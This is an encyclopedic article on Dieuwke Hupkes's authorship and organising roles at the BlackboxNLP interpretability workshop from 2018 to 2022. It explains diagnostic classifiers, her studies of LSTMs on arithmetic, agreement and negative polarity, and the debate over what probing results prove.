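# Dieuwke Hupkes and the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models

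## What BlackboxNLP is and what Hupkes did in it

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop for researchers who study what happens inside neural networks that process language. It first met in Brussels in November 2018, and it takes place alongside the large conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for translation, question answering and other language tasks. Dieuwke Hupkes, who studies how neural networks learn the structure of language, co-authored three papers at the first edition. She joined the organising team for the second edition, in 2019, and stayed on it through the fifth, in 2022.

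### Language models and their hidden states

A neural network uses a fixed procedure to combine an input with a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the right answers. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from their context. Given the words "The letters from the lawyer", it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a good model makes "were" more probable than "was". The model estimates P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of the word at position t given all the words before it.

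To get "were" right, the network has to carry information from the plural "letters" past the singular "lawyer" to the verb. It keeps this information in its hidden state, the list of numbers (often several hundred) that it holds at a given word. Engineers don't decide what any of these numbers represents. That is determined during training, and a person can't tell what the numbers represent just by printing them.

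In 2018 the standard language model was the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory alongside its hidden state. At each word it updates the memory by the rule

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the old memory and gₜ is new material from the current word. The factors fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them at every step from the current word and its previous hidden state. The network keeps most of the old memory when fₜ is close to 1 and discards most of it when fₜ is close to 0. A third factor controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The network does this separately for each number in the list, so it can keep one item while dropping another.

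The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead takes in a whole stretch of text at once. For each word, it weights the other words available to that word and mixes their representations in those proportions, a step called attention. It repeats this through many layers, producing a hidden state for every word at every layer. By the first workshop, the Transformer already led in machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are Transformers.

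### Why the workshop began

Older language software used grammar trees, logical formulas and similar structures that anyone with some training in linguistics could read. Neural networks were more accurate than that software but were not readable in this way. Linzen (2018, *Workshop*) sent out the first call for papers on 17 May 2018, with the complaint that the gains had "come at the cost of our understanding of the system". The workshop's name refers to the same problem, since a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden.

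This also mattered in practice, because high scores were hiding odd failures. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), a report on the first edition of the workshop, describes several. Neural parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, were more sensitive to missing punctuation than the parsers they had replaced. Networks that learned to match opening and closing brackets coped with short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data. Yoav Goldberg, an invited speaker, discussed a comparison of two related designs, the LSTM and the GRU. They usually perform about equally well in applications, but they differ greatly in their ability to count, because the GRU keeps its memory between −1 and 1 and the LSTM does not.

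Alishahi and colleagues grouped the work at the first workshop into four main lines of research. Some researchers altered the input and measured how performance changed. Others tried to extract interpretable information from the hidden states, often with a small second model called a diagnostic classifier, which was the method Hupkes brought. A third group redesigned networks to make them easier to explain, and a fourth tested networks on simplified or artificial languages. More than 600 people attending the main conference signed up for the workshop, a large number for a first edition, which suggests that the unease was shared by many more people than a few specialists.

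### How a workshop of this kind works

A workshop is a small conference, usually a day long, attached to a larger one. BlackboxNLP has been attached to the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) every year except 2019, when it was attached to the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The host conference has to accept the workshop each time. The organisers then publish a call for papers, recruit reviewers, invite speakers, find sponsors and put together the programme.

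BlackboxNLP has accepted two main kinds of submission from the start. Archival papers report finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages and go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The ACL publishes the accepted papers in the workshop's proceedings. Extended abstracts run to two pages, may describe unfinished work or work from another venue, and are selected without double-blind review. Most accepted work is presented on posters, and the programme committee picks some for talks.

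The workshop's review process is quick. In 2018 the submission deadline was 13 July and decisions were due on 3 August, so 45 reviewers had three weeks for about 75 submissions.

This process produces four kinds of credit, which are easily confused. Authors wrote papers that the workshop accepted, reviewers judged other people's papers, organisers took responsibility for an edition, and founders conceived or set up the workshop. The proceedings name the organisers on a separate page but have no separate list of founders, so the best published evidence of who founded the workshop is who organised the first edition.

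### Founder, organiser, reviewer, author

Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University and Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University signed the introduction to the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2018). Their names also appear under the call for papers, which Linzen circulated in May as the contact person. In their joint report on the event, they say they organised the workshop.

Hupkes is not among them. Nor is she one of the 45 reviewers, although Willem Zuidema, her co-author on one of the 2018 papers, is. She took part in the first edition as an author, co-writing three archival papers with different sets of colleagues.

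Later documents also indicate that Hupkes did not co-organise the first edition, in 2018. The website of BlackboxNLP (2019) has short biographies of the organisers, and those of Linzen and Chrupała mention their work on the first edition. Hupkes's biography mentions no such work, only that she is a doctoral student and has five articles relevant to the workshop. The biographies on the website of BlackboxNLP (2020) follow the same pattern, crediting Alishahi with the first edition, Chrupała with the first two and Yonatan Belinkov, a specialist in the internal representations of language networks, with the second. The clearest evidence is Hupkes's own entry on the website of BlackboxNLP (2022), according to which she "has co-organised the previous three editions". Those were the editions of 2019, 2020 and 2021, which excludes the first.

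| Edition | Place and host | Organisers | Accepted | Hupkes's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Brussels, EMNLP | Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała, Afra Alishahi | 33 papers, 23 abstracts | Author of three papers |
| 2019 | Florence, ACL | Linzen, Chrupała, Yonatan Belinkov, Dieuwke Hupkes | 29 papers, 16 abstracts | Organiser; co-author of two papers |
| 2020 | Online, EMNLP | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Yuval Pinter, Hassan Sajjad | 31 papers, 9 abstracts | Organiser |
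| 2021 | Online and hybrid, EMNLP | Jasmijn Bastings, Belinkov, Emmanuel Dupoux, Mario Giulianelli, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | 43 papers, 8 abstracts | Organiser; co-author of two non-archival posters |
| 2022 | Abu Dhabi and online, EMNLP | Bastings, Belinkov, Yanai Elazar, Hupkes, Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe | 37 papers, 13 abstracts | Organiser; co-author of one paper |

Hupkes first appears as an organiser in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2019), for the workshop held in Florence on 1 August. She was the most junior of the four organisers. Linzen and Chrupała were assistant professors, and Belinkov was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard and MIT. In 2020 Hupkes was a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam, and the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2021) list her at Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta.

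The team around Hupkes also changed. Alishahi was an organiser in 2018, a reviewer in 2019 and an organiser again in 2020. Linzen left the organising team after the second edition and reviewed for the third. Belinkov reviewed for the first edition and helped to run the second. He and Hupkes gave the workshop continuity as its founding organisers withdrew, and by 2022 they were the only people who had served on all four organising teams since 2019.

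The table's total of 43 for 2021 combines 41 papers from the workshop's own review with two that came through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by several conferences in the field. For 2022, the introduction to the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2022) gives a figure of 33 archival papers, but this covers only posters. The contents list has 37 because it also includes the four talks on the programme.

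The number of submissions is less certain. The organisers counted 76 for 2018 in that year's proceedings, but Alishahi and colleagues gave 75 in their later report. A late withdrawal or a recount could explain this small difference. The 2022 figure is more doubtful, because that year's introduction also reports "an impressive number of 76 submissions", in a sentence nearly identical to the one from 2018. The two years may have had the same number, but it seems at least as likely that someone reused the old text without updating it, so the 2022 figure is poor evidence that interest in the workshop had held steady or stalled.

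Sources also differ slightly on the date of the first edition. The organisers' report places it in October 2018, while the proceedings are dated 1 November. The call for papers had given 31 October and 1 November as possible dates, which probably explains the error. The proceedings are the better source because they include a full timetable for the day.

### What the lists of names leave open

Being listed as an organiser in the proceedings is good evidence that someone had responsibility for the workshop. It is poor evidence of their influence, because it does not show who chose the invited speakers, matched papers to reviewers, raised the money or settled disagreements over the programme. From 2020 to 2022 the organisers are listed alphabetically, so the order of names does not indicate who led.

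Two changes came in while Hupkes was an organiser. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2020) record the first "shared interpretation mission", a joint task for participants, and by 2022 the published list of topics had grown to include the evaluation of explanation methods and opinion pieces about the state of the field. Hupkes organised both editions with others, and neither change can be attributed to her or any other organiser alone.

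The proceedings also wouldn't show whether someone outside the 2018 list had helped informally with the founding, by suggesting the idea or commenting on a draft of the proposal. Anyone who knew the three organisers could have done so, but nothing in the call for papers, the proceedings, the report or Hupkes's own biographies suggests that she did.

### The workshop since 2022

Hupkes is not listed as an organiser after the fifth edition. BlackboxNLP (2023) met in Singapore on 7 December 2023, organised by Belinkov, Sophie Hao, Jaap Jumelet, Najoung Kim, Arya McCarthy and Hosein Mohebbi. A seventh edition followed at EMNLP 2024. The eighth met in Suzhou on 9 November 2025, and the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) list Dana Arad, Belinkov, Hanjie Chen, Kim, Aaron Mueller, Mohebbi and Gabriele Sarti as its organisers. Hupkes is not on that year's list of reviewers either.

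The 2025 edition received 99 submissions, about a third more than the first, and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. The acceptance rate had fallen from roughly three-quarters in 2018 to a little over half.

The call for papers for the ninth edition of BlackboxNLP (2026) lists eight organisers: Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Nils Feldhus, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti and Martin Tutek. Of the people who ran the workshop with Hupkes between 2019 and 2022, only Belinkov was still on the team. The organisers planned the workshop for Budapest alongside EMNLP 2026, and its website gives the date as 28 October (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The host conference went ahead; Valentin (2026), in *EMNLP 2026*, reported on 3 November that researchers from the German AI centre ScaDS.AI had won an award there.

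## Diagnostic classifiers and the papers Hupkes brought to the workshop

The three papers that Hupkes co-wrote for the first edition all used the diagnostic classifier. Five of her seven co-authors gave student e-mail addresses at the University of Amsterdam, and two of those students, Mario Giulianelli and Jaap Jumelet, later helped to organise the workshop. The networks they studied read text one word at a time and are tiny by present standards, so the findings about them are now of historical interest. The method does not depend on that design, and Alessandro Raganato and Jörg Tiedemann applied it to a Transformer at the same workshop, as Alishahi and colleagues record.

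### How the method works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's hidden states carry the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural. The researcher first freezes the network, so that nothing done afterwards can change its weights. The network then reads a set of sentences, and the researcher records its hidden state h at a chosen word in each and labels it with the right answer, y = 1 for plural and y = 0 for singular. The diagnostic classifier is a separate model trained on these pairs. In its simplest form it computes

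p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The list w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the classifier's probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts only w and b, to reduce the error

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

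which is small when p is close to the right label. The researcher then tests the classifier on sentences that it did not see in training. If it clearly beats a stated baseline, such as the 50% that guessing would achieve on a balanced set, the property is decodable from the hidden states. For a property with several values, the classifier has one set of weights per value. For a quantity such as a running total, it drops the sigmoid and predicts the number directly.

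The idea had several names in 2018. Alishahi and colleagues list four: "auxiliary task", from Yossi Adi and colleagues; "probing", from Alexis Conneau and colleagues; "decoding", from Alishahi's own earlier work; and "diagnostic classifier". The last term appears in the title of *Diagnostic Classifiers*, which Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema wrote for a workshop in Barcelona in December 2016. Other groups were developing much the same technique at about that time, so Hupkes is better described as a co-author of the name and of one version of the method than as the method's inventor. Yoav Goldberg, who had worked with Adi on the "auxiliary task" version, adopted "diagnostic classification" as the general term in the abstract of his keynote at the first BlackboxNLP.

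### Nested arithmetic

The method came out of the question of whether neural networks could help explain how people process language, and in particular how they build the meaning of a phrase from the smaller phrases nested inside it. Hupkes (2020) explored this question in her doctoral dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*. Ordinary sentences mix this nesting with ambiguity, idioms and irregular forms, so in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2018, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) replaced language with fully bracketed sums over the whole numbers from −10 to 10.

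There are two natural ways to work out such a sum from left to right. A recursive strategy finishes each bracket separately, storing the outer result until it needs it again. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and remembers only whether the next number should be added or subtracted. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) they hold different values along the way and reach the same answer:

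| Just read | Recursive value | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

The team trained 20 GRUs, which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, each with only 15 hidden units. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine. Most of the GRUs generalized to the unfamiliar lengths, with errors that grew slowly as expressions got longer.

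Individual units in the best GRU gave only hints about how it managed this. Two changed sharply whenever the sum switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no influence on the answer. Inspecting units one at a time also misses information spread over several units, which a classifier that weighs all the units at once can pick up.

Hupkes and her co-authors trained one classifier to predict the recursive values from the GRU's hidden states and another to predict the cumulative ones. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the first classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the true recursive values, and the second's had a correlation of 0.95 with the true cumulative values. Comparing the two is more informative than a single high score would be, because both classifiers were of the same simple kind and used the same hidden states. Another classifier predicted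 whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode with 98 to 100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% on those with nine.

The fit was still imperfect. The cumulative classifier did very well on expressions that nest to the left, such as ((1 + 2) + 3), and poorly on those that nest to the right, such as (1 + (2 + 3)). The cumulative strategy implies the reverse, because all the brackets in a right-nested sum close at the end, when there are no numbers left to add. The predicted totals also changed smoothly where the strategy's totals jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU followed the cumulative strategy only roughly.

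They kept the classifier linear so that it would read information out of the hidden state without doing much computation. Also at the first workshop, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Tyers (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, instead used classifiers with two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units, to examine a network trained to restore missing word endings in Basque. A stronger classifier can find information encoded in more complex ways, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself. This objection later became central to the debate about probing.

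### Where an LSTM keeps singular and plural

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) took the method from toy arithmetic to a real language model. Hupkes and Zuidema were the senior members of the team. The model was a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on English Wikipedia. Several of the studies below also use it.

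The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The letters from the lawyer were". Linguists call a noun like "lawyer", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, an attractor. The LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 78.1% of natural test sentences and 70.7% of "nonce" sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals.

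The team trained ten classifiers on 1,000 sentences, one for each of five components in each layer: the hidden state, the memory and the three factors that regulate the memory, known as gates. They then tested them separately on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one. Average accuracies were as follows, with chance at 50%:

| Component | First layer, verb right / wrong | Second layer, verb right / wrong |
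|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% / 57% | 90% / 62% |
| Memory | 76% / 58% | 91% / 65% |
| Gates | 68–69% / 55–56% | 86–87% / 60–61% |

Grammatical number was easiest to read from the memory and hidden state of the LSTM's second layer, and much harder to read when the LSTM was about to make a mistake.

Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed a technique from neuroscience to find out when the errors arose. They trained a separate classifier for each position between subject and verb, then tested each one at all the other positions. If the LSTM stored number in the same way throughout, a classifier trained at the subject would also work three words later, but it mostly did not. Classifiers trained on the words in between worked well on one another's positions, which suggests that the LSTM used one format at the subject and soon converted it into a second, more stable one.

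In sentences that ended in an error, classifier accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. A classifier without number information should score about 50%, so the lower score suggests that the hidden states now carried the wrong number, presumably the attractor's. The paper instead interprets the drop as a sign that the states no longer contained number information.

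### Correcting the hidden state

These results located a likely fault, and the team tried to fix it. They let the LSTM read as far as the subject, paused it, and applied classifiers to the hidden state and memory of both layers. They then moved each list of numbers slightly in the direction that reduced the classifier's error, and let the LSTM read on. For the classifier defined above, the rule for this step is

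h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h = h + η (y − p) w

where η is the step size, which they set at 0.5.

An invented example with two hidden numbers shows the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1), b = 0 and h = (0.2, 0.6). The subject is plural, so y = 1.

1. The classifier computes w · h = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which gives p = σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45. It leans slightly towards singular.
2. The error is y − p ≈ 0.55. Half of that, multiplied by w, is a change of about (0.55, −0.275).
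3. The new hidden state is h′ ≈ (0.75, 0.325).
4. Now w · h′ ≈ 1.175, and p rises to about 0.76.

The step is guaranteed to improve the classifier's prediction because it moves h along the classifier's own weights. The language model's choice of verb depends on different weights. If its preference for "were" over "was" is given by a score u · h, then with u = (1, 0) the step raises the score by 0.55. With u = (1, 2), the score changes by 0.55 − 0.55 = 0, and the model is as likely to produce the wrong verb as before. A property can therefore be decodable along a direction that the network doesn't use, and the only way to find out is to check the network's output.

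With the intervention, agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce ones. In a test sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher log probability than the correct "suggests", −5.70 against −5.75. After the intervention the figures were −6.44 and −5.69, making "suggests" clearly more likely. The LSTM's predictions for other words hardly changed.

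The larger of the two gains comes from only 41 natural sentences, so the percentages correspond to a rise from 32 correct to 35. The 369 nonce sentences are better evidence, with a rise from 261 to 279. The procedure needs the correct label for every sentence to know which way to push the hidden state, so it could not repair a model in use, where those labels are not available. It is useful as evidence that the direction the classifier found helps cause the LSTM's predictions. Pushing the hidden state along that direction changed what the LSTM predicted several words later, which an accidental correlation would not explain.

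*Under the Hood* was the last talk of the day in Brussels, and it won the best paper award. Alishahi and colleagues called it "especially illustrative of the focus" of the workshop.

### Self-corrections in dialogue

In the least known of the 2018 papers, *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models*, Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández reported a largely negative finding. They trained networks on artificial restaurant-booking dialogues in which customers hesitate, restart or correct themselves, as in "for six, I mean, for eight people". At the end of each dialogue, the network had to issue a booking request with the right cuisine, place, price range and party size.

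A network trained only on fluent dialogues got 50.4% of these requests right when the dialogues contained hesitations and corrections. When customers corrected themselves, it seemed to choose between the two values at random. A network trained on disfluent dialogues got 98.7% right, compared with 53% for an earlier system with a separate memory. It barely needed the cue phrases "sorry" and "oh no", since the success rate for its responses was still 97% after the researchers removed them from the test data.

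The diagnostic classifiers found little or no sign in the network's hidden states that it had learned how a self-correction is built, from the mistaken words through the interruption to the repair. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. But the result does show that good performance doesn't guarantee the internal structure a linguist would expect.

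### "Any" and the words that license it

Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a licensing context, most often a negation. "He didn't buy any books" is good English, but "He did buy any books" is not. In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) tested whether Gulordava's LSTM language model connects these words with their licensing contexts. They searched about 11.2 million sentences from Google Books and extracted about 112,000 in which "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" licensed a form of "any".

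They began with the LSTM's probabilities, comparing each sentence with a version from which they had removed the negation. But deleting "not" from a real sentence tends to make it odd in general, and the original was less surprising to the LSTM in 92.7% of cases even with the "any" word left out. They therefore also replaced "any" with "some". In the sentences without negation, "any" was more probable than "some" only 19.1% of the time, so the LSTM was responding to the absence of the negation that licenses "any", not just to an odd sentence. The effect faded as the distance between the negation and "any" grew. In nearly half of the examples, the two were only two positions apart.

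A diagnostic classifier then labelled every word by its place relative to the negation's scope, the stretch of the sentence in which "any" is allowed. The five labels were before the scope, the negation itself, inside the scope, the "any" word, and after the scope. The classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on the LSTM's hidden states, compared with 72.5% for the same kind of classifier on a baseline that combined ready-made GloVe word vectors. The gap was wider for whole sentences, with 56.8% labelled perfectly compared with 22.1% for the baseline. The LSTM classifier did worst on words after the scope, where it got 75.2% right, mostly because of longer sentences. The comparison with the baseline shows that the LSTM contributed something beyond the words themselves, but not how much of that came from training.

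Using a linear classifier gave Jumelet and Hupkes an advantage because an LSTM's output layer is also linear. The output layer could therefore, in principle, extract any information that the classifier could extract from the final hidden state. The question for the follow-up was whether the output layer did so in practice.

### Monotonicity

Negation licenses the word "any", which can also appear after "nobody", after "rarely" and in clauses with "if". Linguists have proposed that these contexts share a logical property called downward monotonicity, which means that a statement about a general class implies the same statement about a narrower one. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", but "Mary ate cookies" does not imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies". *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls the rule a good approximation and notes that people's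 judgements of these inferences predict which uses of "any" they accept.

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, including Hupkes, trained new LSTMs to see whether they had learned monotonicity. Across nine types of context, the researchers' classifier separated downward-monotone contexts from upward-monotone ones with 97% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on eight types and tested it on the ninth, accuracy ranged from 66% for superlatives to 97% for negative determiners such as "no", so the LSTMs represented the different contexts in only partly the same way.

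The team next compared the classifier's weights w with the LSTM's output-layer weights for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, which amounts to measuring the angle between w and u in the invented example above. They ranked the words by how closely their weights aligned with w. Eleven negative polarity items had a median rank of 9, compared with about 25,000 expected by chance. The direction that separated the contexts was thus very nearly the one along which the LSTM raised the probability of "any" and "ever".

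Jumelet and colleagues also tested whether the classifier had merely learned to detect places where "any" is likely. They removed every sentence containing one of 40 expressions like "any" from the training text and trained the LSTMs again. The classifier still reached 95%. They then trained further models with the expressions removed from only one type of context at a time. These LSTMs still gave the expressions a higher probability in the proper version of that context than in the improper one in 65 to 89% of cases, compared with 72 to 93% before.

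Retraining on filtered text is stronger evidence than a probe score alone because it rules out a specific rival explanation. But it doesn't show that the LSTMs could draw the inference from cookies to chocolate cookies. They may have relied on some other feature these contexts share, a possibility noted in the paper.

### A handful of units

The intervention in *Under the Hood* could change every number in the hidden state, so it gave no indication of how many of them mattered. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, a paper at the fifth edition with Hupkes as third author, set out to find the smallest set of units that would do the job. They did without a diagnostic classifier and changed the hidden state directly:

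h′ = (1 − m) × h + m × v

The method learns a mask m, which contains a 1 for each unit to overwrite and a 0 for each unit to leave alone, and a vector v of replacement values. It searches for a mask that makes the LSTM switch from the verb form it would otherwise predict to the other one, with penalties for each extra unit overwritten and for changes to its other predictions. Checking every combination is infeasible, since even sets of up to four units would take more than a trillion (10¹²) evaluations, so the search lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training and rounds them at the end.

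In Gulordava's LSTM, which has 1,300 hidden units, changing an average of 5.7 units at the subject reversed 91.5% of the choices between singular and plural verbs. Changing an average of 5.3 units reversed 93.9% of the choices between "he" and "she" after an occupation such as "ranger". When the team applied the change at every word, not just at the subject, two units were enough to reverse 95.8% of the verb choices. One of these was unit 776, which Yair Lakretz, Hupkes and others had identified in 2019 by switching units off one at a time. Five newly trained LSTMs gave similar results, averaging 4.7 units and 88.7% of choices reversed.

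These percentages count every reversal, whether it made the LSTM's choice right or wrong, so they measure control over that choice and can't be compared with the agreement accuracies from 2018. They are stronger evidence than a high probe score that the LSTM used these units. De Cao and colleagues also argue that the units have no other discernible role, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test sentences were short and built from fixed templates, and the units could still have other roles in ordinary text. De Cao and colleagues expected the method to carry over to Transformers, but tested it only on LSTMs.

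## What a successful probe proves, and how the workshop treated the question

Researchers who report a successful probe usually want to draw a conclusion about the network. They first show that a property is decodable, meaning that a diagnostic classifier predicts it from the hidden states better than a baseline does. They then infer that the hidden states carry the property, that the network learned it in training, and that the network uses it to produce its output. Each of these inferences needs evidence beyond that for the previous step.

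### Do the hidden states carry it?

This step is safe. A classifier that beats guessing on unseen sentences must be getting help from the hidden states, because it has no other input. In fact the step may be so safe that it tells a researcher nothing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as an estimate of mutual information:

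I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, in bits, before anyone looks at the hidden state h, and H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They applied this to BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence its own distinct set of hidden states, so in principle the sentence could be recovered from them. Taken together, the states then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This argument doesn't depend on training, so it would also hold for a network with random weights, provided that network also gave different sentences different hidden states.

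### Did training put it there?

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, raised this problem at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and language modelling, and compared them with untrained LSTMs with random weights. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its "supertag", one of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the amount of labelled data they used to train the probes.

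| | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained language model | 97.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.8% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the best model on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. It also beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 14 points on supertags, so its hidden states must have contained some information about the surrounding words.

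Zhang and Bowman argued that an untrained LSTM mixes neighbouring words into its hidden state in a random but recoverable way, so a large probe with plenty of examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Two results support this. With 1% of the data, the probe had too little to memorise, and the untrained LSTM fell below the simple baseline while the best trained model still did well. When probes had to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state, they did better with the untrained LSTMs than with any of the trained ones. The trained language models gave better tags while keeping less of the raw wording, so they had learned some grammar, though a high probe score alone could not have established that.

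### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help here. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They then defined

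selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

and tested several probes on ELMo, a set of word representations taken from a large LSTM language model:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

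The first two probes scored almost the same on the real tags. The second also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe was almost equally accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) and on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. The probe on ELMo was therefore relying much less on the identity of the word and more on something ELMo had learned in training.

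Hewitt and Liang cited the arithmetic study by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as an example of careful task design, which is another way to put a probe's accuracy in context. The study compared two strategies. A probe that could compute any answer itself would have matched both, but the results clearly favoured one.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks, partly because they saw no difference between a probe that finds the structure and a probe that learns the task. A probe's error gives an upper limit on H(y | h), so a better probe always gives a closer estimate of the information in the hidden states, and a weak one can only underestimate it. They also argued that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task each word has one fixed label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. A probe therefore scores higher on selectivity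 if it is bad at memorising, although people memorise a great deal when they learn a language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new type of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations don't help a probe predict random labels. Hidden states usually reveal which word the network is reading, and a probe needs that information to learn the random tags in a control task.

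The case for the strongest probe is sound if the question is how much information the hidden states contain, but Pimentel and colleagues had already shown that this question has a known answer. In their experiments, they compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. For English parts of speech, the starting uncertainty was 3.61 bits, of which fastText left 0.39 and BERT left 0.23. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT left as much uncertainty as fastText or more. BERT's hidden state identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract that information from a limited amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop arguing about the size of probes and work out what "ease of extraction" means.

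### Measuring the effort

A few weeks earlier, Voita and Titov (2020) had offered one answer in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 when p is 0.99. The total also includes bits for the probe, since the receiver doesn't have it.

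One way to include that cost is to send the labels in blocks. The first block, 0.1% of the data, goes without any probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later labels. A probe that needs many examples does badly on the early blocks, and the total grows.

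Code length separated cases more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random matrices, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. They also tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Ranking the real and random tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

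Voita and Titov also explained why the earlier remedies had worked. Zhang and Bowman had reduced the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang had reduced its size. Both changes indirectly penalised the probe for effort. Of the available measures, description length seems best suited to the claim researchers usually want to make, that training has organised a property so that a later computation could easily extract it.

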